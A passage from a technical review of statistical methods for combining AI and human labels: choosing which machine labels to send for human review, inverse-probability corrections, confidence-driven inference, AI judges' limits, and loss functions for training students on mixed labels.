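To test the rule, Koomullil hid the human labels and revealed only those that each rule selected. A statistical model trained on two thirds of the sample made the predictions, and the test used the other third. With 100 reviews, the typical error in the estimated total was $0.16 billion, half the $0.32 billion from selecting by money alone. Those 100 reviews don't include the human labels used to train the model. In a separate test that counted every human label towards the budget, the error with 100 labels was still 42% lower than with selection by money alone. The reduction was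 only 9% to 36% when one person's labels or the majority's were treated as correct, so the benefit depends partly on whose judgement is used as the reference.

Poorly calibrated predictions made the rule worse than selecting by money alone. Koomullil repeated the test on the whole sample with a predictor that put most descriptions close to 0 or 1. Confidently wrong labels had almost no chance of review, and the typical error with 100 reviews was $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion when selecting by money alone. Basing half of the selection on money alone reduced the error to $1.41 billion.

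The formula can also account for reading time. With a budget of 705 words and good predictions, accounting for the length of each description let people read 140 descriptions instead of 94 and cut the typical error from $0.96 billion to $0.86 billion. The gain is modest, perhaps because half of these descriptions are no longer than six words.

### When reviewers have limits

Ranking the labels does not settle who reviews them. A team may have one specialist with an hour to spare and several general reviewers with a day each. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best allocation under limits, can choose the labels and the reviewers together. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if reviewer j checks label i and 0 otherwise, let wᵢⱼ be the expected benefit, and let Nⱼ be the number of labels that reviewer j can take. The problem is to

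maximise Σ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for each label and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Nⱼ for each reviewer.

For error correction, wᵢⱼ is the error score times the chance that the reviewer would fix the error. Suppose three labels have error scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A specialist, who can take one label, would correct 95% of errors on any of them. A general reviewer, who can take two, would correct 90% of errors on the first label, 40% on the second and 85% on the third. Giving the specialist the label with the highest score fixes 1.69 errors on average, but giving the specialist the second label fixes 2.08.

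The difficult part is estimating how likely each expert is to be right on a given case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains a model to do this. The training data needs only one expert's decision per case, which is what most past records contain. A solver then assigns the cases without exceeding any expert's workload limit.

Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba (2026), in *Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling*, use linear programming to divide labelling work between people and language models. They report accuracy comparable to other methods, while keeping the assignment within the limits. Their earlier Japanese paper, *マッチング数制約下でのアノテーション検証割り当ての自動化* (2024), assigned the checking of labels in a similar way. The method learned its weights from labels with known answers and gave extra credit to checkers who were right when others were wrong.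 When crowd workers and a group of AI systems each checked half of the labels, accuracy was 80.0% without the extra credit and 80.9% with it, both better than random assignment. When the checkers were six AI systems, the extra credit lowered accuracy. A simple estimate of what each checker is good at may therefore be enough.

### How large the budget should be

Reviews find fewer errors further down a well-ordered list. In the ten-item example, the first three reviews find 2.3 errors on average, the next three find 1.0 and the last four find 0.7. The ideal budget in that example is four reviews, but they find only 2.7 of the 4.0 expected errors because the scores, though perfectly calibrated, leave uncertainty about which labels are wrong.

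To judge whether more reviews are worthwhile, it helps to know the error rate among the labels that nobody has reviewed. Gulati and Wunder derive it from three other quantities:

remaining error rate = e × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

where e is the annotator's error rate, R is the share of errors found and b is the share of labels reviewed. The next table applies this to the results that Lin and colleagues obtained at the ideal budget, with GPT-4o checking its own labels.

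| Dataset | Errors per 100 reviewed labels | Errors per 100 unreviewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 57 | 19 |
| CIFAR10 | 51 | 6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51 | 14 |
| Emotion | 48 | 11 |
| Irony | 39 | 31 |
| Stanford Cars | 24 | 8 |

If the ranking still helps beyond the ideal budget, the next reviews should find errors at a rate between those in the two columns. For irony, where the critic did barely better than chance, the two rates are close, so extra reviews would find errors almost as often as the earlier ones.

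On four of the six datasets in the buffer test by Lin and colleagues, a 10% buffer nearly closed the gap to students trained only on human labels. But the gaps at the ideal budget ranged from 0.4 to 3.9 percentage points, and some were small compared with the noise. On the irony dataset, the gap was 2.0 points, while the accuracy of the student trained on human labels had a standard deviation of 3.2 points over five runs.

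The description is also ambiguous about the size of the buffer, which could be 10% of the ideal budget or 10% of the whole dataset. On CIFAR10, that means either 576 or 5,000 extra reviews. At the rates in the table, reviewers would find at most about 300 of the 2,805 remaining errors in 576 reviews, but could find most of them in 5,000. A team copying the method should treat 10% as a starting point and track how many errors reviewers find in the last few hundred reviews.

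If the budget is open to negotiation, costs can set it directly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) compares the expected loss from accepting a machine's reading of a document with the expected loss from having a person check it. In terms of the error score, a review pays when

ε > c/L + r

where c is the cost of the review, L is the loss from an error and r is the chance that the label is still wrong after review. Suppose a review costs 26 cents and r is 5%. If an error costs $1, the cut-off is 0.31, and four of the ten labels in the example are worth reviewing. At $10 an error, the cut-off falls to 0.076 and all ten are worth it. If an error costs only 20 cents, the cut-off is above 1 and no review pays, however suspicious the label looks.

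## Estimating rates and averages from mixed labels

Correcting only the labels that a critic flags can bias an estimated rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, reviewers corrected all 300 false alarms but none of the 400 misses. This moved the estimated rate of hateful comments from 10% to 7%, further from the true rate of 11%.

After a review like this, all the error in the rate comes from the labels that nobody checked:

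bias = (1/N) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ), summed over the unreviewed items

Here ŷᵢ is the machine's label and yᵢ is the label a person would give, with 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless. The 400 misses make the estimated rate 4 percentage points too low. The reviewed labels don't show this error, because they all came from the top of the critic's list and the misses were further down.

### Correcting the machine's average

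The remedy is to select the reviews at random, with known probabilities, and use them to estimate how far off the machine's average is:

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ ŷᵢ + (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) × δᵢ/πᵢ

The marker δᵢ is 1 if a person reviews item i and 0 if not. Dividing by πᵢ, the item's chance of review, is called inverse-probability weighting. A reviewed item that had a 1-in-20 chance of review counts 20 times, once for itself and 19 times for similar items that nobody reviewed.

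The proof that this estimate is unbiased takes two lines:

1. δᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, so δᵢ/πᵢ averages πᵢ × (1/πᵢ) = 1 over repeated draws.
2. Item i therefore contributes ŷᵢ + (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) = yᵢ on average, and θ̂ averages to the mean human label.

The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the annotator or the critic is. Bad labels and bad error scores make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. The proof does require πᵢ to be above zero for every item, because an item with no chance of review always contributes ŷᵢ, even when ŷᵢ is wrong. Thresholding gives B items a π of 1 and the rest a π of 0, so the formula reproduces the biased rate. The proportional rule also gives a π of 0 to any label with an error score of exactly 0. Setting a minimum probability solves the problem, but the minimum shouldn't be tiny, because an error found on an item with a 1-in-1,000 chance of review counts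 1,000 times.

Suppose the 500 reviews cover about 112 of the 1,000 comments marked as hateful and 388 of the other 9,000. On average, people find 34 false alarms, each representing about 9 in the full dataset, and 17 misses, each representing about 23. Subtracting about 300 false alarms and adding about 400 misses raises the estimate by 100 comments, from 10% to the true 11%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is about 1.1 percentage points. With 500 random human labels and no AI labels, it would be 1.4 points, and people would have to label about 800 comments to reduce it to 1.1. However, this method leaves more wrong labels in the dataset than thresholding does, because the reviews correct only about 51 labels, while thresholding corrected 300.

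The version with equal review probabilities is a form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and other statisticians introduced in 2023. In 2024, Zrnic and Candès extended it to probabilities that vary from item to item and called the extension active inference. The same correction works for regression coefficients, where the corrected value ŷᵢ + (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)δᵢ/πᵢ replaces each label, and for a student model's training loss.

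### The square-root rule

Any set of positive probabilities gives an unbiased estimate, so the best set is the one with the least random error. If each item gets its own independent draw, the variance of the estimated total is

Σ σᵢ²/πᵢ − Σ σᵢ²

where σᵢ² is the expected value of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² before the review. Only the first sum depends on the review probabilities. Raising πᵢ slightly reduces that sum at the rate σᵢ²/πᵢ². If this rate differed between two items, shifting some probability towards the item with the higher rate would lower the variance without changing the budget. At the optimum, the rate is therefore the same for every item, which makes πᵢ proportional to σᵢ:

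πᵢ = B × σᵢ / Σσ

An item's chance of review should be proportional to the expected size of the machine's error on it, measured as the root mean square σᵢ. For a right-or-wrong label, the squared error is 1 with probability εᵢ and 0 otherwise, so σᵢ = √εᵢ. If a probability comes out above 1, the fix is the same as for the proportional rule.

The proportional rule does no better here than reviewing items uniformly at random. Under uniform review, π = B/N and the first sum is N × Σε/B. Under the proportional rule, each of the N items contributes εᵢ/πᵢ = Σε/B, so the sum is the same. The proportional rule finds more errors, but it reviews safe-looking labels so rarely that each error it finds among them gets a very large weight. These two effects cancel exactly as long as no probability hits the cap of 1.

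The next table compares the rules on the ten labels with error scores from 0.9 to 0.1, again with three reviews and calibrated scores.

| Rule | π for the label scored 0.9 | π for the label scored 0.1 | Errors found | Variance of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 9.33 |
| Proportional | 0.68 | 0.08 | 1.71 | 9.33 |
| Square-root | 0.47 | 0.16 | 1.46 | 8.01 |
| Thresholding | 1 | 0 | 2.30 | 0, but biased |

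On ten items, thresholding may give the better estimate. It leaves 1.7 errors on average, so even if they are all in the same direction, the total is off by less than the square-root rule's standard error of 2.8. But thresholding's bias in the estimated rate doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With 10,000 items in the same proportions and 3,000 reviews, thresholding could be off by 17 percentage points, while the square-root rule would have a standard error of 0.9 points.

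Koomullil's rule for sampling grant descriptions, covered above, is the square-root rule with each description weighted by the grant amount. Overconfident predictions, which nearly doubled the error in that test, are the main practical danger. The square root reduces this danger somewhat, because if the critic's score for a label is 100 times too low relative to the others, the chance of review is only 10 times too low.

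### Confidence-driven inference

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) turned the square-root rule into a working method for social scientists. They asked GPT-4o for a label and then, in a second prompt, for the probability that the label was correct. As human labels came in, they trained a small model to predict a machine label's squared error from this stated confidence, updating it about every 50 to 100 labels. They set each item's probability of human review in proportion to the square root of its predicted squared error. The small model can thus learn, for example, that labels with a stated confidence of 90% are correct only 70% of the time on this task.

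To guard against bad machine labels, the method also multiplies every ŷᵢ in the correction formula by a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the weighted human labels remain, and λ = 1 gives the formula above. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed λ, so the method picks the value with the least variance. In the hate-speech example with uniform review, the best λ is about 0.66, which cuts the standard error from 1.15 to 1.06 points.

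The safeguard guarantees that using the machine labels won't make the estimate worse for a given set of review probabilities, but it doesn't correct for badly chosen probabilities. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that if the stated confidence is misleading enough, the estimate can be worse than one from the same number of randomly chosen human labels.

The method was tested on 5,480 online requests rated for politeness, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles with a political leaning. The table gives the results with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means the 500 labels were as informative as 650 randomly chosen ones without AI help. The last column shows how often a nominal 90% confidence interval built from AI labels alone contained the right answer.

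| Quantity estimated | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, uniform review and λ = 1 | Coverage, machine labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and stance | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

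The method needed about 250 to 750 human labels, depending on the task, to match the precision of 1,000. The 319% gain is an outlier. The same requests and human ratings gave a gain of only 30% for hedging, so a team planning a study should expect results closer to the lower figures.

The stance result shows that overall agreement with human labels is a poor predictor of whether a particular estimate is accurate. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels more closely on stance than on politeness or political leaning, yet using its labels alone gave an association in the wrong direction, and none of the resulting intervals contained the correct value.

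### When the AI labels are worth paying for

When the dataset and the number of reviews are fixed, the only choice is which items to review. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) drops both restrictions. The user has a budget, a large supply of items, a cheap "weak rater" and an expensive "strong rater". Spending more on the strong rater leaves less money for rating new items.

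If every item has the same chance p of going to the strong rater, the best rate is

p = √( (m/c) × e/(V − e) )

where m and c are the prices of a weak and a strong rating, e is the weak rater's mean squared error and V is the variance of the strong ratings. For yes-or-no labels, e is the error rate and V is θ(1 − θ), where θ is the true rate. If e is at least V × c/(c + m), the weak rater isn't worth using with this correction, and the whole budget should go to the strong one.

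This condition is harder to meet when one class is rare. With 11% hateful comments, V is 0.098. The annotator in the example is right 93% of the time, so e is 0.07 and the condition is met. At the prices from the ACT comparison, where a machine label costs about a fortieth of a human one, people should label a quarter of the comments. The scheme then saves only about 14% of the money that humans alone would need for the same precision. An annotator that marked every comment harmless would save nothing, even though it would be right 89% of the time.

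When the chance of a strong rating can vary, the optimal policy is the square-root rule with a cap, and every item above the cap goes to the strong rater. In simulations and real data, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this policy helped most when the weak rater was accurate, cheap, and able to identify the items where its errors were concentrated. For yes-or-no labels, the first and last conditions are in tension because an annotator that is almost always right has little variation in its error rate for the policy to exploit.

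The best results came from estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 in head-to-head comparisons. For a typical error of 5 points, the active policy cost about 40% as much as using the strong rater alone. But the strong rater in this test was another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the policy's settings came from earlier comparisons between other models. The gains were smaller when the settings came from the first 200 items instead.

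They also tested the policy against human judgements of whether a question-answering system's answers were correct and supported by the cited document. Varying the review probability was little better than using the best fixed rate. A policy that knew the weak rater's errors exactly often did much better, so the uncertainty estimates were what limited performance. In the three-step scheme, the critic provides those estimates.

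### Using probabilities instead of hard labels

The correction formula works with any number for ŷᵢ, and a probability is often better than a hard 0 or 1. Suppose the annotator marks a comment as hateful and a calibrated critic gives that label an error score of 0.9. The best value for ŷᵢ is then 0.1, the probability that a human would label the comment hateful. Using these probabilities reduces σᵢ² from ε to ε(1 − ε). In the ten-item example, this lowers the variance under uniform review from 9.33 to 4.01, and switching to the best review rule lowers it only a little more, to 3.87. With well-calibrated scores, improving the guesses can therefore reduce the variance far more than choosing the right items to review.

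*Beyond Hard Labels* tests a version of this idea with the annotator's own probabilities. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B each assigned a probability to every category for news sentences, online comments and protest reports. The paper then compares the same regressions run with the probabilities and with only the most likely category. Using the probabilities directly in the correction formula reduced the error in the coefficients by 3.4% to 20.8% across the nine combinations of model and dataset.

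A second method first trains a small model to predict the human label from the annotator's output and other known facts, such as the platform. This learned correction already removed much of the error, so using probabilities reduced the remaining error by only 0.6% to 4.1%. Using probabilities saved 5.7% to 11.9% of the human labels on the news sentences and 6.8% to 11.1% on the protest reports. On the online comments, the saving with 150 human labels ranged from about zero to 5.7%. These savings are modest, but they require no extra human labels because the team only has to ask for probabilities and keep them.

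In the same experiments, the crude version of the correction, applied directly, did not always reduce the error. On the protest reports, with 450 human labels, the typical error from human labels alone was 5.19 percentage points. Directly correcting hard labels raised it slightly, to 5.21 to 5.40 points depending on the model, while directly correcting probabilities lowered it to 4.38 to 4.53.

Uncorrected machine labels did even better on that dataset, with errors of 3.41 to 4.06 points. The correction reduces bias but adds random error, so it makes estimates worse when the machine's bias is small. On the news sentences, the learned correction helped Qwen3-32B, reducing its error from 12.3 to 11.5 points with hard labels and from 16.8 to 11.3 with probabilities. A researcher can't tell which case applies without human labels, and an uncorrected estimate has no valid margin of error.

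### Buying comparisons as well as labels

Asking people to compare two labels can sometimes be cheaper than asking them for a full label. If two models rate the politeness of a request at 12 and 17, a person may find it easier to say which score is closer to correct than to choose a score themselves. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a budget between such preferences and full labels.

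Preferences can't replace labels entirely. As long as labels contain some information that preferences lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of labelled items approaches zero. This is the same condition as π > 0, in another form. In the simplest case, where the probabilities don't depend on the item, the theory also gives a price test. Some preferences belong in the optimal mix if

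(price of a label) / (price of a preference) > (information gained from a label) / (information gained from a preference)

with both gains measured relative to having the machine ratings only. If a preference adds a fifth as much information as a label, for example, preferences are worth buying once a label costs more than five times as much.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on 5,512 requests from the politeness data, with ratings from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. When a label cost 20 to 200 times as much as a preference, the method gave shorter confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on labels. However, the experiment derived each preference between the two machine ratings from the stored human scores instead of asking people to compare them, so every preference was correct. Real comparisons would contain mistakes, and people might need almost as long to make one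 as to rate the request themselves, which would put the price ratio far below 20.

### Significance tests

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested these methods on a much larger scale and got less favourable results. They had 18 models label data for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that the full set of human labels supported.

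It made little difference whether the human-labelled items were chosen at random, by lowest stated confidence, or with the active sampling from confidence-driven inference. How the analysis used the labels afterwards mattered more. The plain three-step scheme would replace some machine labels with human ones and analyse the mixture as if it were all human. Doing this produced false positives in 30% to 38% of the cases where no real difference existed, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

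Confidence-driven inference brought false positives down to the nominal rate with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning, a related correction that uses a learned prediction of the human label, also reduced them substantially. But corrected analyses missed real differences much more often than analyses of the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because a valid confidence interval from 100 labels is wide.

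More troubling, human labels alone did better on average than any of the corrections. Baumann and colleagues measured risk as the average of the false-positive rate and the rate of missed or reversed differences. The risk was about 20% with 1,000 human labels and no AI labels, compared with 31% with the best models' labels alone.

This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Gligorić and colleagues reported for the same method. One likely reason for the difference is that λ is only guaranteed to keep machine labels from making an estimate worse when samples are large. With few human labels, the estimate of λ is itself noisy, and Choi and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which this noise was a substantial problem. The range of tasks also differs. One study covered five estimates and the other covered thousands of hypotheses, many of them on tasks that the models labelled badly. The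 models were also no newer than GPT-4o and Qwen3, and more accurate models would leave smaller errors to correct. But accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, since on one task, labels with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 96% still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

### How much a judge can save

With human labels drawn at random, unlimited free machine labels and the best λ, the correction reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of

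1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between machine and human labels. Halving the work therefore takes a correlation of at least 0.71. In the hate-speech example, r is 0.63 and the factor is 1.65.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model whose answers it marks, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

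A simplified version shows where the limit comes from. It assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and does better than chance, that people check a random sample, and that the model is right more than half the time. Suppose the model is right on 90% of questions and the judge's verdicts are wrong on 10%. The judge is most useful if it catches every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting right ones. Even then, it rejects 20% of the answers, and only half of those are wrong. The squared correlation is 0.44, and the saving is a factor of 1.8. In general, the factor is at most twice the model's accuracy, so it never reaches 2.

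The same algebra applies to labelling. If the AI annotator's error rate is at least as high as the share of the rarer class, its labels can't halve the human work under these assumptions. A good critic offers a way around this limit because it adds error scores to the yes-or-no labels, and the analyst can use those scores to judge which labels to trust.

Choi and colleagues calculated the savings for recent models with a different correction. People check some answers to measure how often the judge accepts right answers (s) and wrong ones (a). The judge then marks everything else, and if it accepts a share q of all answers, the estimated accuracy is

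(q − a) / (s − a)

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 40% of wrong answers and 75% of all answers, the estimated share of right answers is (0.75 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 70%. When the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are close, dividing by their difference magnifies every error in the measurements.

On the MMLU-Pro questions, only 6 of the 56 pairs of models needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, reduced the number by a factor of 1.45. Using Claude Sonnet 5 to judge GPT-5.5 would have taken four times as many human labels as the audit, despite Sonnet's high share of correct verdicts. On MMMU-Pro, no pair saved any labels. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that people can find the right numbers of correct and incorrect answers to check without extra work. This method can need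 more human labels than the audit because it uses them only to measure the judge and ignores what a random sample of them would show directly about accuracy.

Whether an AI judge saves money also depends on its fees. Using GPT-5.5 to judge Llama-3.1-8B saves money if a human label costs more than about 9 cents, but for the least favourable of the six pairs, the break-even price is $21.55 per human label.

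A simpler use of AI confidence worked better in the same study. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers into bands by stated confidence, simulated a random audit within each band, and weighted the results by band size. With 200 human labels allocated in proportion to band size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points. A plain random audit of that size would have an error of about 2.8 points, and would need roughly 50 more labels to match the banded audit. The ideal allocation, which requires knowing the true spread of errors in each band, would have reduced the error only to 2.41 points. Dividing the 200 labels equally among the bands raised it to 4.56 points, because most answers fell into a few high-confidence bands that then received too few checks.

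## Training a model on mixed labels

A student model learns by adjusting its parameters, written θ, to reduce a loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. If the student gives the training label a probability of p, the item's loss is −log p, which is 0 at p = 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. When a dataset has both human and machine labels, whoever trains the student must also decide how much each label counts towards the loss.

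Lin and colleagues take the correction formula for averages and put losses in place of labels:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ [λℓ̂ᵢ + (ℓᵢ − λℓ̂ᵢ) × δᵢ/πᵢ]

Here ℓ̂ᵢ is the student's loss on the machine label and ℓᵢ is its loss on the human label. As before, δᵢ marks the reviewed items and λ sets how much the machine labels count. Lin and colleagues call this the ACT loss, and each selection rule has its own version of it.

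| Rule | Loss for item i |
|---|---|
| Thresholding | λℓ̂ᵢ + (ℓᵢ − λℓ̂ᵢ) × δᵢ |
| Proportional rule | λℓ̂ᵢ + (ℓᵢ − λℓ̂ᵢ) × δᵢ × Σε̂ / (B × ε̂ᵢ) |
| Logistic weighting | λℓ̂ᵢ + (ℓᵢ − λℓ̂ᵢ) × δᵢ × (1 + exp(−β(ε̂ᵢ − α))) |

With thresholding, the two λ terms cancel for a reviewed item and leave ℓᵢ, and only λℓ̂ᵢ remains for an unreviewed item. The loss is therefore cross-entropy with weight 1 on each human label and weight λ on each machine label. At λ = 1 it is unweighted cross-entropy on the corrected dataset.

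Under the random rules, a reviewed item contributes ℓᵢ/πᵢ − λ(1/πᵢ − 1)ℓ̂ᵢ. With π = 0.25 and λ = 1, the human label has a weight of 4 and the machine label has a weight of −3. If the labels agree, the weights sum to 1. If they differ, training pushes the student towards the human label and away from the machine label. The −3 cancels the machine labels of three similar items that nobody reviewed.

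### Two theoretical results and their flaw

Proposition 5.1 of the ACT paper covers the loss at λ = 1. It states that the loss is an unbiased estimate of the one that human labels on every item would give, and that its variance is

Var(L) = (1/N) × ( Var(ℓ) + E[(ℓ − ℓ̂)² × (1/π − 1)] )

The second term arises because humans review only some of the items. It is zero if the machine labels are all correct, or if every wrong label is certain to be reviewed. If a wrong label has a 1% chance of review, the term multiplies its squared loss difference by 99.

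Theorem 5.2 compares the parameters θ_A learned with the ACT loss and the parameters θ_H learned from human labels alone. It makes three assumptions:

- The loss is μ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature μ.
- Swapping a machine label for a human one changes an item's gradient (its push on the parameters) by at most C.
- Every reviewed item had a review probability of at least q.

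Then, with probability at least 1 − p,

‖θ_A − θ_H‖ ≤ √( 8c₁ log(2/p) / (μ²N) ), where c₁ = (1 − q)C²/q

Lin and colleagues use this bound to argue against the proportional rule, whose q is close to 0 in their data. The value of q is typically around 0.8 for logistic weighting and exactly 1 for thresholding.

At q = 1, however, the bound is false, as the earlier hate-speech example shows. There c₁ is 0 and so is the bound, which implies that a student trained after thresholding would end up with exactly the parameters that human labels would have given it, however many errors the critic missed. A student that predicts a single rate θ for all comments and trains on the squared error (θ − y)² meets the assumptions, with μ = 2 and C = 2, and learns the average label. It would learn 11% from human labels, but it learns 7% after thresholding.

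The mistake is that q covers only the reviewed items. Both results rely on the proof for inverse-probability weighting, which fails under thresholding because every unreviewed item has π = 0. The theorem's proof also requires a minimum dataset size that the theorem doesn't state, and this minimum becomes infinite at q = 1. Lin and colleagues attribute the performance gap that remained in their experiments to errors the critic missed, but according to their theorem those errors would be harmless.

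Logistic weighting keeps π above zero, so the proposition applies to it, but this gives little real protection. With β = 100, an item whose error score is 0.2 below α has about 2 chances in a billion of being reviewed. If a person did review it, it would have a weight of nearly 500 million. In practice nobody reviews it, so it keeps its machine label, as it would under thresholding.

Strong convexity is also a problem. Lin and colleagues give cross-entropy as an example of a strongly convex loss in their conference slides, but for a neural network, cross-entropy isn't even convex in the parameters.

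A simpler bound does hold for thresholding. At λ = 1, its gradient differs from the human-label gradient only on the missed errors. If there are M of them and the loss is strongly convex,

‖θ_T − θ_H‖ ≤ (M/N) × C/μ

where θ_T stands for the parameters learned after thresholding. In the hate-speech example, M/N is 4% and C/μ is 1, so the bound is 4 percentage points, which is exactly the gap. More data doesn't shrink it unless the share of missed errors falls too. In return, no label ever counts more than once, and training stays stable. Thresholding accepts some bias for much lower variance.

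### How the students performed

Lin and colleagues trained ResNet18, a small image classifier, on the three image sets, RoBERTa-base on the tweets, and BLIP-VQA on the radiology questions. GPT-4o was both annotator and critic, and each dataset had its ideal budget. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last row, calculated from the published counts, gives the percentage of training labels still wrong after thresholding.

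| Training labels and loss | CIFAR10 | Fashion-MNIST | Stanford Cars | Emotion | Irony | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 88.66 | 93.01 | 87.88 | 81.82 | 70.18 | 67.81 |
| Machine labels only | 81.55 | 82.86 | 83.68 | 78.96 | 60.71 | 61.03 |
| Corrected labels, plain cross-entropy | 85.59 | 87.50 | 85.88 | 80.82 | 67.83 | 61.83 |
| Proportional rule | 64.70 | 69.27 | 11.54 | 79.87 | 65.66 | 62.55 |
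| Logistic weighting | 87.73 | 89.73 | 86.19 | 81.44 | 68.49 | 67.73 |
| Thresholding, λ tuned | 87.95 | 89.16 | 86.00 | 81.41 | 68.21 | 67.02 |
| *Labels still wrong* | *5.6* | *10.7* | *7.3* | *9.3* | *20.7* | *13.1* |

Thresholding and logistic weighting differed by at most about 0.7 points. Lin and colleagues recommend thresholding because its cut-off follows directly from the budget, while logistic weighting needs values for α and β. Both rules came within 2 points of full human labelling on five datasets. On Fashion-MNIST the gap was 3.3 points with logistic weighting and 3.9 with thresholding, even though people had reviewed 22% of the images.

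A better critic helped the student only a little. On Stanford Cars, the best and worst critics were nearly 18 points apart in ABS, but the students trained on the resulting labels scored 86.21% and 85.21%.

### Why the proportional rule collapsed

On all three image datasets, the proportional rule did worse than leaving every machine error in place. On Cars, the student ended at 11.54%.

This can happen because of the weights. Suppose the critic's error scores for Cars add up to the budget of 778, as calibrated scores would. Each label's review probability then equals its error score. A wrong label with a score of 0.01 has a 1% chance of review. If a person reviews it, the human label gets a weight of 100 and the machine label a weight of −99. The student trained on batches of 32 images, most with a weight of about 1, so that one human label has more than three times the weight of the other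 31 images in its batch combined.

Such cases may not be rare, because the critic was weak on this dataset. If all 594 errors that thresholding missed had scores of 0.01, the proportional rule would select about six of them, and each would appear in all ten passes through the data. The negative weight is also harmful in itself, because it lets the student lower its loss without limit by making the machine's label ever less probable on that one image, even if it learns nothing about cars. When λ is below 1, even labels that the reviewer confirms can get large weights, such as 40.6 at λ = 0.6 and π = 0.01.

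The small budget that Lin and colleagues blame can't be the whole explanation. The CIFAR10 budget was only slightly larger, at 11.5% of the images against 9.6% for Cars, and that student still reached 64.70%. Cars also had 196 classes instead of ten, batches of 32 instead of 4,096, and a different optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes). Training on the other datasets used Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each change and so limit the effect of a single huge gradient. The experiments don't separate these possible causes.

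Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023) met a milder version of the problem in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*. They used the same kind of loss but chose the items for human labelling uniformly at random, so every human label had the same weight. Minimising the loss directly could still make training unstable, so they multiplied the correction by t/T in pass t of T. Training began on the machine labels, and the correction reached full strength in the last pass.

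On a 100-class set of 120,000 photographs with 20% of the images labelled, this method beat simply mixing the two kinds of label by 5.5 points for one of the two students. On a smaller version with 100 images per class, it lost by 0.4 points at the same share. Correcting the bias is therefore feasible when the weights are moderate, but with little data the added variance can cancel the benefit. Lin and colleagues did not test a minimum review probability, but one of 0.05 would keep the proportional rule's weights at 20 or below.

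### What λ was tuned on

The plain cross-entropy and thresholding rows use the same labels, and their losses differ only in λ. Lin and colleagues tried λ values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Tuning λ raised accuracy from 85.59% to 87.95% on CIFAR10, by 1.7 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 5.2 points on VQA-RAD, but by at most 0.6 points on the other three datasets.

The paper lists a training set and a test set for each dataset but no separate validation set, and does not say which data were used to choose λ. If λ was chosen by test accuracy, the tuned results are too favourable, because the best of five settings looks better than it is. If all five settings were equally good and their results varied independently, the best five-run average would beat any given one by about 1.16 standard errors. Based on the spread of the plain cross-entropy runs, that is 0.3 points on CIFAR10, 0.4 on Fashion-MNIST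 and 1.7 on VQA-RAD, which is too small for luck alone to explain the gains there. On emotion, irony and Cars it is 0.6, 1.5 and 0.1 points, which is about as large as the observed gains or larger.

A team should choose λ using human-labelled items kept out of training. These should come from a random audit, because the items a critic flags are an unusual sample. For the same reason, there is a limit to how far λ can usefully fall. In the hate-speech example, 200 of the 500 reviewed comments are hateful, so at λ = 0 the one-rate student would learn a rate of 40%. Lin and colleagues tried milder values. On CIFAR10, λ = 0.6 raises the human labels' share of the total weight from 11.5% to 17.8%.

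### Unbalanced data and an older method

Two more tests used datasets with rare classes. AlleNoise contains product listings, and Lin and colleagues kept 20 sports and travel categories with similar names. The largest category was 27 times the size of the smallest. The student scored 90.14% after thresholding and 91.54% with human labels. On a version of CIFAR10 whose most common class has 100 times as many images as its rarest, the scores were 68.32% and 70.29%. Both gaps are about as large as the spread between runs. Neither test included a student trained on machine labels alone, so it's unclear how much the reviews contributed.

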